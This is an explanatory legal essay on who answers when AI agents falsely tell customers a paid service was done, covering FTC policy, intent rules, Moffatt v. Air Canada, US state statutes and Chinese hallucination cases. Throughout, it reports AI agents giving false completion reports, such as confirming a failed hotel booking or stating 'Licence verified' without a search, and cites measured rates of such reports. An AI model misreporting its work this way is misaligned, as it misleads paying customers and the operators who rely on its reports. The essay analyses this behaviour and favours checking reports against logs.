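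The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reasons that AI companies have told the public, expressly or by implication, that their systems aim to produce the best output that technology and resources allow. Customers therefore expect a system to pursue the objectives they give it. The agency concludes that a company that trains its system to pursue something else, such as a political goal or the avoidance of liability under a state law, is likely to deceive customers unless it discloses this prominently.

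The FTC limits the theory in footnote 46, where it takes the view that hallucinations do not "in and of themselves" create a problem under Section 5 or the agency's other statutes. It reasons that they come from "technological and resource limitations that AI systems necessarily reflect" and not from a decision to put other objectives ahead of the user's. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) quotes both passages in a comment submitted with 20 other attorneys general. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the FTC also states in the footnote that misrepresenting how likely hallucinations are could still be deceptive.

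At the end of August 2026, a month after the comment period closed, the Federal Register still listed the document as a proposal. The FTC appears not to have issued a final version by early December. Even a final version would only explain how the FTC reads Section 5, and courts could read it differently.

### How far the footnote would help a vendor

The footnote makes sense for the promise the FTC had in mind. If a company promises that its system aims for the best available answer, an honest mistake does not break the promise, but secretly building the system to aim for something else does. "Licence verified" is instead a claim that a search took place. If no search took place, the claim is false whatever the developer trained the model to aim for.

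The proposal also concerns companies that market AI systems, according to its summary in the Federal Register. That description fits a developer selling a chatbot better than it fits the home-repair platform, which sold a licence check. The homeowner may not have known that an AI agent would do the work. If a human clerk had skipped the search and typed the same two words, the message would have been just as false, and it is hard to see why using software instead should improve the platform's legal position.

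Finally, the words "in and of themselves" do not rule out a case based on additional facts. Here, the platform took $25 for a search, did not carry it out, and kept the money.

The footnote would still help vendors. The FTC seems unlikely to pursue an isolated hallucination after publishing such a view, and a vendor's lawyers would cite the footnote early in any investigation. But it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and the 21 attorneys general behind the Massachusetts comment asked the FTC not to adopt the statement at all.

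### Objections to the distinction

Most of the groups that commented wrote about ideology, free speech and states' powers, but a few of their points are relevant to unintended errors.

The attorneys general warned against a sweeping exemption because AI changes quickly. They argued that developers may eventually be able to prevent hallucinations, and that any that remain would then reflect design choices. This has already started to happen with completion reports. A checker like the one Yang and colleagues built can catch most unfaithful claims about coding work, so sending unchecked reports is, to some extent, a company's choice.

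ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a law firm's critique, accuses the FTC of misunderstanding how companies build AI systems. A joint comment by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) explains the technical objection in more detail. Developers make value judgments throughout training, including when they collect human preferences between outputs, so there is no neutral model for a company to distort. The three groups were attacking the FTC's theory of steering, but their point also makes it harder to separate a design decision from a technical limitation. For example, people chose the graders that OpenAI blamed for its o3 model's false claims, even though nobody chose the claims themselves.

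A vendor might also borrow the same groups' argument that Section 5 covers what a company claims about its product and does not let the FTC "regulate the substance of what their systems say." An agent's report is something a system says, but the groups accept that the FTC may pursue specific false statements tied to concrete commercial injuries. A message falsely telling a customer that the seller has done the work she paid for is such a statement, as is a false line on an invoice.

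In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026), a former head of the FTC's policy planning office, is more supportive of the footnote. He calls it a sensible limit and wants the agency to expand it. He would also confine the steering theory to objectively verifiable matters, such as whether a system "consulted identified sources." A false claim to have searched a licence register would be among the clearest cases under that approach, so even this defence of the footnote gives the platform little help.

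Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026) object in *Comments of Free Press* that the distinction departs from the FTC's past practice. Their support is thin, because the Consumer Finance Monitor article they cite contrasts the footnote with the work of another agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB).

In a 2023 report on banks' chatbots, the CFPB warned that when the law requires a financial institution to give accurate information and the institution relies on a chatbot to provide it, "being wrong may violate those legal obligations." The bureau made no exception for errors caused by the technology. The warning concerned information that the law already requires financial institutions to give accurately, which does not include a travel site's booking message. The report was a study, not a binding rule, and the underlying banking laws do not depend on it. Its influence has presumably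 shrunk since May 2025, when the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents and was retreating from much of its earlier work. Consumer Finance Monitor already refers to the report as past guidance.

### Why Section 5 does not require intent

A company can violate Section 5's ban on deception without choosing to deceive, because none of the test's three elements concerns intent. The FTC restates part of this rule in the 2026 proposal, calling a company's motives "irrelevant to the application of Section 5." Sayyed agrees that the principle is well settled, citing a federal appeals court's 2005 decision in *FTC v. Bay Area Business Council* and the FTC's 1991 ruling against Kraft.

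A hallucination is not deliberate, unlike a company's decision to distort its outputs for a good cause. A vendor could raise this distinction in its defense, but the Supreme Court addressed innocent misstatements in *FTC v. Algoma Lumber Co.* (1934), when it upheld an order against companies that sold a yellow pine as "California white pine." Justice Cardozo wrote that there is a kind of fraud in "clinging to a benefit which is the product of misrepresentation, however innocently made." A platform that discovers the search was never done and keeps the $25 is in much the same position.

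There are also practical reasons not to require intent. An FTC order mainly protects future customers, who need the protection whether or not anyone meant to mislead earlier ones. Evidence of intent also tends to be internal to the company, so a regulator may struggle to find it. If the law required intent, a business could reduce its legal risk by letting software write its messages and having staff review them less.

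### The Hungarian cable bill

The EU Court of Justice reached the same result in a case that did not involve software. In *UPC Magyarország* (C-388/13), a subscriber to a Hungarian cable company asked which period his latest bill covered. The company gave him an end date that was a month too late. He cancelled as of that date, and the company then demanded about €18 for the extra weeks. The Hungarian consumer authority fined the company about €85.

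The company argued that it had made an isolated clerical mistake, which was very likely true. In 2015 the EU Court of Justice held that the wrong answer was still a misleading commercial practice. It did not matter that the company had acted unintentionally, that only one customer was affected, or that he could have worked out the right date himself. The court relied partly on Article 11 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, under which authorities can act against a misleading practice without proving intention or negligence.

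The case closely resembles one involving a false completion report, because a customer asked a company about its own service, received a confident wrong answer and acted on it. A traveller who is wrongly told "Your room is booked" loses more than the €18 that customer lost. The court's reasoning does not depend on whether a person or a program made the mistake. Good faith can still affect the penalty, since the directive requires penalties to be proportionate.

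A business can breach section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law without intending to mislead. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can take civil action against a misleading practice without proving intent. A UK trader prosecuted for a misleading action can raise a due diligence defence, but must show that it took all reasonable precautions to avoid the offence. A trader that never compared its agent's reports with the log would find this difficult.

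### Checking the report against the log

Some false outputs are hard for any company to prevent, because a general-purpose chatbot makes a vast number of statements that only an outside source could confirm. A claim that a paid service has been completed is easier to check, because it concerns the company's own work and the company usually already has the evidence.

In the hotel example, the travel site's software received the reservation system's error message before the agent wrote "Your room is booked." A programmer could have made the site withhold any confirmation until the hotel returned a booking number, as conventional booking software does. The site could also have copied that number from the hotel's reply instead of letting the model write one. The licence check is almost as simple. The platform could withhold the word "verified" unless the log contained a successful search for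 that electrician.

These safeguards undercut the FTC's reason for treating hallucinations leniently. A company can check a language model's report before sending it to a paying customer, even if the model's limitations may be unavoidable for now.

The argument is weaker for less structured work. A log may show that an agent received 40 photographs of a house, but not that anyone took them at the right address. Checking a claim such as "reviewed all the documents" against a long list of file readings takes some judgment, and even the checker by Yang and colleagues missed some unfaithful claims. Sometimes the vendor holds the log while another business sends the message. A company could therefore run a sensible check and still send some false reports.

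A company whose AI agent falsely reported a completed service because of an unintended software error would have a better defence wherever the law considers fault. It would not have a complete defence to a deception claim, because the FTC does not have to show that the company was careless.

Carelessness can also support a separate charge of unfairness. A practice is unfair under Section 5 if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) do not discuss hallucinations, but they cite the FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system produced false matches. The FTC criticised Rite Aid for failing to monitor or test the system's accuracy, even though the company presumably did not intend the false matches.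 EPIC also notes that a small harm to many people can be a substantial injury, so a loss of only $25 per customer could qualify if many customers are affected.

### Where knowledge matters

The vendor's argument that the error was unintended is stronger when the FTC seeks money. A company can violate Section 5 innocently, but the FTC generally must show more than an innocent violation to make it pay.

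For decades the FTC obtained refunds by suing directly in federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which authorises injunctions. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) does not authorise monetary relief. The FTC can still ask a court to stop a deceptive practice. To recover customers' money under Section 19, it must usually win an administrative case first, then sue and persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the practice was "dishonest or fraudulent."

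The AMG decision gives a vendor significant protection. Suppose the licence platform sent 2,000 false verifications before anyone noticed, then corrected the fault at once. The FTC could seek an order against future false reports, but it would have trouble showing that a reasonable person in the platform's place would have recognised the practice as dishonest. The customers might have to recover their $50,000 some other way. If the platform had seen the logs and carried on charging, dishonesty would be much easier to show. Section 19 lets the FTC skip both the administrative case and the dishonesty test if the company broke one of the agency's trade regulation rules.

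Civil penalties, which punish a company and go to the government, also depend on knowledge in most cases. The FTC ordinarily cannot obtain them for a first violation of Section 5. It can seek more than $50,000 per violation from a company that broke an FTC rule if the company knew, or a court can fairly infer from the circumstances that it knew, that the rule prohibited its conduct. It can also seek penalties from a company that knew the FTC had already condemned the same practice in a litigated order. A company that violates an order against itself can face penalties without the same proof of knowledge, so false reports made after such an order would be much riskier for the company than the first ones.

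State consumer statutes differ on whether a business must have known that its statement was false. Colorado's applies to certain false statements about services only if the business made them knowingly or recklessly. Kansas requires only that the business had reason to know. The Texas ban on claiming work that nobody performed does not mention knowledge, but a customer who proves that the business acted "knowingly" can recover up to three times her economic loss. Texas defines "knowingly" as with actual awareness, which a court may infer from objective signs.

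California comes closest to accepting the vendor's argument. Under section 1784 of its Civil Code, a company owes no damages under the state's list of deceptive practices if it proves that the violation was unintentional and resulted from a genuine error despite reasonable procedures to prevent such errors. It must also offer an appropriate remedy. This protects a platform that checked its agent's reports, missed a false one and refunded the customer. A platform that did not check them would struggle to show that it had reasonable procedures.

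Of the possible claims, fraud requires the most serious fault. Since *Derry v. Peek*, an 1889 English case that American courts also cite, the usual rule has been that a false statement is fraudulent if the person making it knows it is false, does not believe it, or is reckless about whether it is true. An isolated hallucination would not meet this standard. A customer who cannot prove fraud may still have a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which requires only a lack of reasonable care, although many courts restrict such claims when the loss is purely financial.

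### What published error rates do to a claim of ignorance

All these rules raise the question of what a company knew. A vendor can truthfully say that it did not know about the particular message the homeowner received. Its claim that it did not know agents could falsely report finishing a task would be less convincing, because Anthropic's system cards include measurements of such reports and several research groups have published rates for them.

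A company can know that its software has a fault without knowing that the fault has occurred in a particular case. General research on the fault would probably not prove "actual awareness" under the Texas statute that one licence report was false. It would be much stronger evidence that a Kansas company had reason to know, or that a Colorado company was reckless in selling unchecked reports.

The distinction between a knowing misstatement and an unintended error is less reassuring when a company handles a large volume of work. If a platform ran 100,000 licence checks a month and its agent misreported 0.18% of them, the rate at which Anthropic's automatic check flagged Mythos 5.1 during training, customers would receive 180 false reports a month. Anthropic did not measure licence checks, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. But a company working at that scale could hardly expect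 it to be zero, even if it didn't know which customers were affected.

A vendor can often fairly object that laboratory rates don't predict its own product's rate, since the studies used demanding tasks and their results varied widely. But it can measure its own rate by comparing a sample of reports with its logs. If it never does, it is largely responsible for the uncertainty, and the Rite Aid case suggests that the FTC may count the failure to test against it.

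Arguing that hallucinations are inevitable is also risky for the vendor. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which opposed the FTC's proposal, notes that a public database lists 1,797 legal decisions involving hallucinated material. It also cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 76% of Americans said they could trust AI only some of the time or hardly ever. A vendor could use this evidence to argue that customers should expect mistakes, but it also suggests that the vendor expected them. And a homeowner who generally distrusts AI still would not know whether this particular search took place.

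Published error rates also matter for the second half of footnote 46. The law firm Spencer Fane's summary, *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), warns that a company could still deceive customers by overstating how rarely its system makes mistakes. A vendor that had read the research and still promised near-perfect reliability would get little help from the leniency in the footnote's first half.

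The travel site's position changes again with the first credible complaint. Once the traveller calls from the front desk and the site's staff find the hotel's error message in the log, the site knows that at least one of the agent's reports was false. If it then refuses a refund or leaves the agent running unchanged, it can no longer attribute those decisions to a hallucination.

### The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

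The FTC may soon learn more about what the leading developers knew. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents. In mid-October, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency had sent both companies civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena used to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. CBS News also covered the demands in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

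Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) gives more details from Curi's unnamed source. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The source said the investigation focused on potential consumer protection violations and that the FTC planned to compel senior AI executives to testify about their products.

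No public account of the investigation connects it to false completion reports. The marketing materials could still become relevant to such reports, because the FTC could compare what the developers told customers about reliability with the error rates in their own safety documents.

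## Which company answers for what the agent says

An AI agent has no legal personality and no money of its own, so a customer who is falsely told that a service was completed has to find a company to hold responsible. Several companies are often involved. A hotel can blame the vendor that supplied its booking agent, the vendor can blame the developer of the underlying model, and the developer can blame the way the other two set the model up.

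### The company that put the agent in front of the customer

The deployer is usually the easiest of these companies to hold responsible, because it chose to let the agent speak to its customers. Even so, Air Canada disputed that it was responsible for what its agent said in a case about a bereavement fare.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for a flight from Vancouver. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to another page on the site that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked flights in both directions at the normal price, applied for the discount within a week, and spent months asking for a partial refund. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had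 used "misleading words", but the airline refused the refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

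Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission." He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule on the linked page, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a company's website against another. Finally, the airline relied on the terms of its tariff but never produced them, so Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence.

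The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what he paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The decision has less legal weight than its fame suggests. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list on the law of obligations, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but the airline had given him no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the decision offers little guidance on how much testing would have been enough.

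The reasoning in Moffatt's case still applies easily to a false completion report. A traveller who reads "Your room is booked" on a hotel's website has even less reason to check elsewhere than Moffatt did, because the hotel is the obvious source of information about its own reservations.

The UK's regulator, the CMA, takes a similar view of the deployer. In its guidance of 9 March 2026, it tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does," even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A letting agency that buys an agent for checking tradespeople from a software vendor would therefore be responsible to its own customers if the agent falsely reported "Licence verified."

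The CMA expects businesses to test an agent before deploying it, or to check that the supplier has done so. They should then monitor whether it delivers the right results, with a person actively checking its work. If something goes wrong, they should fix it quickly, especially if the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers. In an example close to the problem of half-finished work, the CMA says a price comparison service whose AI agent searches for the cheapest deals should disclose how much of the market the agent looked at and what data it searched.

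The CMA warns in its guidance that a business is ultimately responsible if its AI agent does something illegal. The guidance is not legislation, and following it does not guarantee immunity. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may also have to compensate customers. For a travel group with a turnover of £2 billion, the maximum fine would be £200 million, although a handful of false bookings would hardly justify a fine near that amount.

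### Apparent authority

If its AI agent is compared to an employee, a hotel might reply that it never authorised the agent to confirm a room without a reservation number, just as a shop might say that it never allowed a clerk to give refunds. The law of agency, which governs when one person's words or acts bind another, has a long-standing rule for this situation.

Agency law distinguishes actual authority, which is what a business has told its representative to do, from apparent authority, which depends on what the business has led others to believe. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone may act for a business and that belief is traceable to something the business did. A secret instruction limiting the representative's authority does not defeat apparent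 authority, because the customer cannot know about it.

A branded assistant fits this description well. The hotel puts the agent on its own website, under its name, and invites guests to book through it. A guest who believes the agent can confirm a room believes what the hotel intended. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that courts should hold businesses to their chatbots' promises on this basis, since customers cannot tell which promises the business has authorised.

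But the belief has to be reasonable, and Hinojosa's opening example shows how a customer might fail that test. According to a Reddit post, a customer of a small British business spent an hour persuading its chatbot to offer larger and larger discounts, until it produced a code for 80% off. When the customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds, the owner cancelled it and refunded the deposit. A customer who has to work that hard for a discount has reason to suspect that the business would not agree to it, unlike someone who asks a booking agent for a room and receives a confirmation.

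Applying the doctrine to software raises a technical legal problem, because the *Restatement* treats a computer program, which is not a person, as an instrument of its user rather than as a legal agent. This probably makes little difference to the customer. If the agent is only an instrument, the hotel has made the false statement itself, much as it would by printing the wrong date on a letter. Rivers reached his result in *Moffatt* this way, without discussing apparent authority.

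US deception law also holds companies responsible for what their representatives tell customers. In *Standard Distributors v. FTC* (1954), a federal appeals court held that a company could be liable for its salespeople's misrepresentations even though it had tried to prevent them. By the same reasoning, a hotel could be liable if its agent invented a confirmation number, even if the hotel had instructed the agent never to do so.

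### Laws against the "AI did it" defence

Two US states have written the answer to Air Canada's argument into legislation.

Utah acted first, with a Utah Code provision headed *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024) that took effect on 1 May 2024. The legislature replaced it a year later with a version that is now section 13-77-102. Under the bill that introduced the replacement, a business that breaks certain consumer laws does not escape liability because generative AI produced the unlawful statement, carried out the unlawful act or helped to bring it about.

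A platform that sends a false "Licence verified" message in Utah cannot defend itself by showing that a language model wrote the message. But the rule covers only the statutes that the state's Division of Consumer Protection administers and enforces. It does not mention claims for breach of contract or negligence. It also does not change the elements of each offence, so if a statute applies only to businesses that act knowingly, the state must still prove knowledge. Mondaq's *Utah Enacts AI Focused Consumer Protection Bill* notes that the 2024 act gave customers no new right to sue.

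California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm." The section is not limited to consumer statutes, and it can cover the model developer, the vendor and the deployer. But it prohibits only that one argument, and the law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted."

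Defendants keep every other affirmative defence and may offer evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the comparative fault of other people or entities. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments in September 2025 clarified how the bill affects these defences and evidence.

If the false licence check happened in California, the home-repair platform could not argue that its agent had acted on its own. It also could not assign part of the blame to the software, which is neither a person nor an entity. It could argue that the false report caused no loss because the homeowner would have hired the electrician anyway, or blame the vendor for supplying a faulty agent. It could presumably also use the section 1784 defence for genuine errors.

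The forbidden argument may be hard to separate from the permitted ones. A company that says "the model did something nobody could have predicted" is making much the same point as one that says "the AI did it", but it can present this as evidence about foreseeability. That argument would be weak for a false completion report, because developers and researchers have published measurements of the behavior. It would be stronger for a failure nobody had seen before.

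Neither state's rule creates new liability, so the customer or regulator still has to prove a violation of some other law. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee discusses AB 316 alongside the state's existing negligence rule, which makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care.

### The promise in Hangzhou

A Chinese court reached the opposite result in a case where the AI made an even more explicit commitment than Air Canada's chatbot. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), an analysis by two lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, gives the fullest account in English. The court announced its decision in late December 2025, and the press reported it widely in January 2026.

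A user asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and received false information about a campus. When he objected, the chatbot insisted it was right, offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong, and suggested he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

The court held that the promise did not bind the company. AI has no legal personality in China and cannot form a legal intention of its own. The chatbot was not the company's agent, representative or messenger, and there was no evidence that the company had used it to convey a decision to pay compensation. The court also thought that the user could not reasonably rely on such a statement because generative AI is so unpredictable.

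The remaining issue was the false information. The court classified the chatbot as a service, not a product, so the user had to prove fault. Chinese rules require providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy but do not require every answer to be correct. The court considered it technically unrealistic to check every answer from a general chatbot. The company had warned of possible errors on the welcome page, in the user agreement and prominently on the screen, and had used the safeguards normal in its industry. The court found no fault and no actual harm, and neither side appealed.

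Despite their different results, the Hangzhou decision and *Moffatt* both depended on whether the company had taken reasonable care. The Chinese company showed the court what it had done to prevent errors, while Air Canada showed the tribunal almost nothing. Moffatt had also lost money, and the Hangzhou user had not. The decisions differ most clearly on reliance, since Rivers thought it reasonable to trust an airline's chatbot about the airline's own fares.

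Several parts of the Hangzhou court's reasoning would count against a vendor that cited the case to defend its agent's false completion reports. The court excused the company from checking its chatbot's answers because a general chatbot faces questions on every subject, which is not true of a booking agent. The offer of 100,000 yuan was also unrelated to the chatbot's function, whereas a booking agent is meant to confirm reservations. Finally, the court found no evidence that the company used the chatbot to convey its decisions, but a hotel does use its agent to tell guests that it has accepted their bookings.

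Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG who has summarised the Chinese cases, concludes that companies with more control and more commercial benefit should expect a higher duty. On that reasoning, a paid booking service would be less likely to receive leniency than a free chatbot. The Hangzhou decision does not bind Western courts, but a judge could use it as a model of what reasonable care involves.

### The suits against Doubao

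A later lawsuit over ByteDance's Doubao, the most widely used AI app in China, is closer to the facts of *Moffatt*. Sixth Tone's *AI Hallucinates Flight Refund, Sparking Memes in China* reported that a user cancelled a flight after Doubao told him the fee would be 5%. The actual fee was 40%. Doubao then offered him 600 yuan (about $90) and generated a "compensation agreement," but he never received the money, and Doubao said that as an AI it could not make transfers. He wrote on social media that he had sued on 12 May 2026, and later deleted the post.

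This user says he lost money, which the Hangzhou user had not done. But Doubao was advising him on another company's rules, so he cannot simply rely on Rivers's point that an airline is responsible for its own website. The written compensation agreement may not help him much either if the court follows the Hangzhou ruling.

The Chinese business outlet 财通社's article *4亿人都在用的豆包，今天成了全网最大的笑话* (2026) found no further news of the case in mid-September. It also described a second suit, by a man who had asked Doubao to choose an auspicious date for his mother's burial. After the family had notified relatives, Doubao changed its answer and called the date unsuitable. A county court in Zhejiang has heard the case. Doubao's operator denies any fault, while the plaintiff argues that its general warnings were inadequate and that its standard terms unfairly shift responsibility to users. A lawyer quoted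 in the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊's report *男子问AI选母亲下葬日；办完丧事后亲戚车祸重伤，男子决定起诉* (2026) thought the plaintiff would struggle to prove fault and causation, since a wrong answer alone would not be enough. The plaintiff's claimed loss includes a relative's car accident, so the case is a poor test of ordinary commercial claims.

Sixth Tone also reports that Doubao drew attention in May 2026 for fabricating confirmations of restaurant reservations. It adds that a Chinese court had held the search company Baidu liable for defamation the month before, because its AI-generated results falsely linked a lawyer to crimes and Baidu had failed to remove all of the material despite repeated complaints. So even where the law requires fault, a company that ignores complaints can lose the protection it would have had for an innocent error.

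### An assistant that works for the customer

It is harder to say whom an agent represents when it is a personal assistant. A hotel's agent speaks for the hotel, but a traveller's assistant contacts the hotel on the traveller's behalf. The assistant's vendor might say that it merely supplied a tool that the traveller used.

The argument depends on treating two kinds of message as the same. When the assistant asks the hotel for a room, it communicates for the traveller, who may have to honor the booking. When it tells the traveller that the room is booked, it reports on the vendor's service. The traveller did not write that report and could not check it when it appeared. The vendor built or chose the software that produced it and usually holds the log. Under the deception rules described earlier, the natural reading is that the vendor made the statement to its own customer.

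Vendors often try to settle the matter in their terms of use, which describe the assistant as a tool that is nobody's agent and cannot bind the platform or any travel company. *AI Concierge Services*, a blog post on booking bots by the law firm Morgan Lewis, considers these labels relevant but not necessarily decisive. How the service works, what the company has told customers and how it confirms bookings may also matter. A vendor that presents its product as a hands-free booking service will find it hard to argue that customers should have treated its confirmations as suggestions.

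The assistant's operator may also have interests that conflict with the user's. In August 2026, TechNode's *Doubao Introduces a 12% Service Fee for Hotel Bookings* (2026) reported that Doubao had started charging a separate fee on hotel bookings made through its channel on ByteDance's local-services platform. A traveller may think of such an app as her own assistant while its operator earns money from each booking. The fee weakens any claim that the operator is uninvolved in the transaction, though it does not make the app the hotel's representative.

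The traveller could still bear some responsibility. If she asked for "Naples" without saying whether she meant Italy or Florida, and then approved an accurate summary of a booking in Florida, the vendor would have a good argument that she contributed to the error. That defence does not work for an invented confirmation number, because no instruction she gave could have made the number real.

### The model developer

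A customer will usually find it difficult to pursue a claim against the company that trained the underlying model. That company has no contract with the homeowner who paid for a licence check, did not advertise the check, and may not know that the platform exists. The platform decided to use the model for licence checks, wrote the instructions, and either connected it to the state register or failed to.

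A developer that sells an agent directly to the public is also its vendor, and answers for the agent's reports like any other vendor. The company in the Hangzhou case had both roles because it ran a chatbot based on its own model.

When the developer supplies only the model, a customer might sue for negligence, arguing that the developer released a model it knew was prone to false completion reports. In California, AB 316 would prevent the developer from arguing that the model acted autonomously. But the customer would still have to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care and that its carelessness caused the loss. Limits on negligence claims for purely financial losses could also defeat her claim, and the developer could argue that the platform should have compared the report with the log.

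The safety documents that developers publish support both sides of that argument, because they show that the developer knew about the problem and that it warned the businesses using its models. A platform that ignored the warning looks more responsible for the result than the developer that gave it. The developer's position would be worse if it had measured a high rate of false reports but told vendors the model was reliable.

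### Supplying the means of deception

A business can also violate Section 5 of the US FTC Act by giving others the means to deceive the public, even if it never dealt with the customer. Lawyers call this the "means and instrumentalities" theory.

The theory goes back to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery Co.* (1922), in which the Supreme Court upheld an order against a manufacturer that had labelled underwear as wool or merino when it was partly cotton. The shops that bought the underwear knew what the labels meant, but their customers did not. The Court held the manufacturer responsible because it had supplied the false labels that misled the customers, even though it had not sold to them directly.

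The FTC applied the theory to generative AI in September 2024, when it charged Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant with a feature for writing customer reviews. According to the complaint, the feature could turn a few words from a user into a review with details the user had never supplied, and some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. The FTC alleged that Rytr had supplied the means of deception and had also engaged in an unfair practice. Its final order, in December 2024, barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews or testimonials.

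Two of the five commissioners dissented. One, Andrew Ferguson, objected that the agency was condemning a tool with lawful uses because some people might use it for fraud. Ferguson became chairman in January 2025, and that December the FTC reopened the case and set the order aside, citing the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It concluded that the complaint did not meet the FTC Act's requirements and that the order unduly burdened innovation.

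The reversal makes the current FTC unlikely to pursue a model developer merely because a vendor's agent sent false reports, especially since a general-purpose language model has far more lawful uses than a review generator. But the FTC withdrew an order that Rytr had agreed to, and no court ruled on the theory. *Winsted* remains good law, a later commission could return to it, and state attorneys general can interpret their own statutes differently.

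The facts of Rytr also differ, because a subscriber knew whether he had bought the product he was reviewing, and any deception depended on his decision to publish. A vendor's agent that wrongly reports "Licence verified" gives a home-repair platform a statement that is already false, and the platform may pass it to the homeowner in good faith. In this respect the agent is more like the mislabelled underwear than the review generator, so the objection that a tool merely *could* be misused is weaker.

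The comparison with underwear is imperfect because the manufacturer's labels were false by design, while most of an agent's reports may be true. The theory would fit best if a vendor supplied inspection firms with an agent that filled in "inspected, no defects" whether or not it had received any photographs. It might also apply to a vendor that learned its agent was inventing licence checks and kept selling it unchanged. A developer whose model occasionally produces a false report in another company's product is in a very different position from either vendor.

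In a contrasting case from China, the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ordered two AI service providers to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan for mass-producing fake product endorsements, Jiang reported in May 2026 in *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme*. The platform, not a misled customer, brought the claim, which was for unfair competition. An industry analyst quoted in the Hangzhou government's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* (2026) saw nothing wrong with using AI to help write advertising copy, but objected to tools that fabricate consumer experiences. The FTC originally tried to draw a similar distinction in Rytr.

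### The same hotel room under two arrangements

Who is responsible for the traveller's nonexistent $600 booking depends largely on whose agent wrote "Your room is booked."

In the first arrangement, the hotel buys the agent from a vendor and uses it on its own website. The hotel answers to the traveller because it made the false statement through its own booking channel, and under the CMA's guidance the supplier's role is no excuse. The traveller can ask for the $600 back and claim for negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt did. She may also be able to argue that the agent had apparent authority to accept her booking, which would mean the hotel had contracted to give her a room.

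The amount she recovers can depend on which claim she brings. Suppose she could have booked elsewhere for $650 if she had known the truth, but has to pay $900 on the night. A misrepresentation claim of the kind Rivers allowed would give her $250 on top of the refund, putting her where she would have been without the false statement. A contract claim would give her $300, putting her where she would have been with a real booking. The hotel can then try to recover its losses from the vendor under their contract, but the traveller doesn't have to wait for the result.

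The travel site in the original example is in much the same position as this hotel. The site took the money and confirmed the room through its own agent, so it answers for the false confirmation even though it owns no rooms.

In the second arrangement, the traveller subscribes to a personal assistant from an independent vendor. The hotel's system correctly reported to the assistant that the booking had failed, and the hotel did nothing to suggest that the assistant spoke for it. The hotel therefore does not owe her a room, but it must return the $600 if it received the money. Her claim for the false report is against the vendor. If the hotel had listed the assistant as an official booking partner, she would have some basis for arguing that the assistant had apparent authority to confirm rooms.

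The model developer is a remote target in both arrangements, unless it also runs the assistant.

The answer is different in the second arrangement if the hotel uses its own AI agent. Suppose the traveller's assistant asks the hotel's agent for a room, the hotel's agent falsely replies that it has booked one, and the assistant accurately passes on the reply. The traveller sees the same words on her screen as before, but this time the false report came from the hotel. The vendor's log is her best evidence of that.

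## Earlier enforcement over scans, inspections and verifications that were not done

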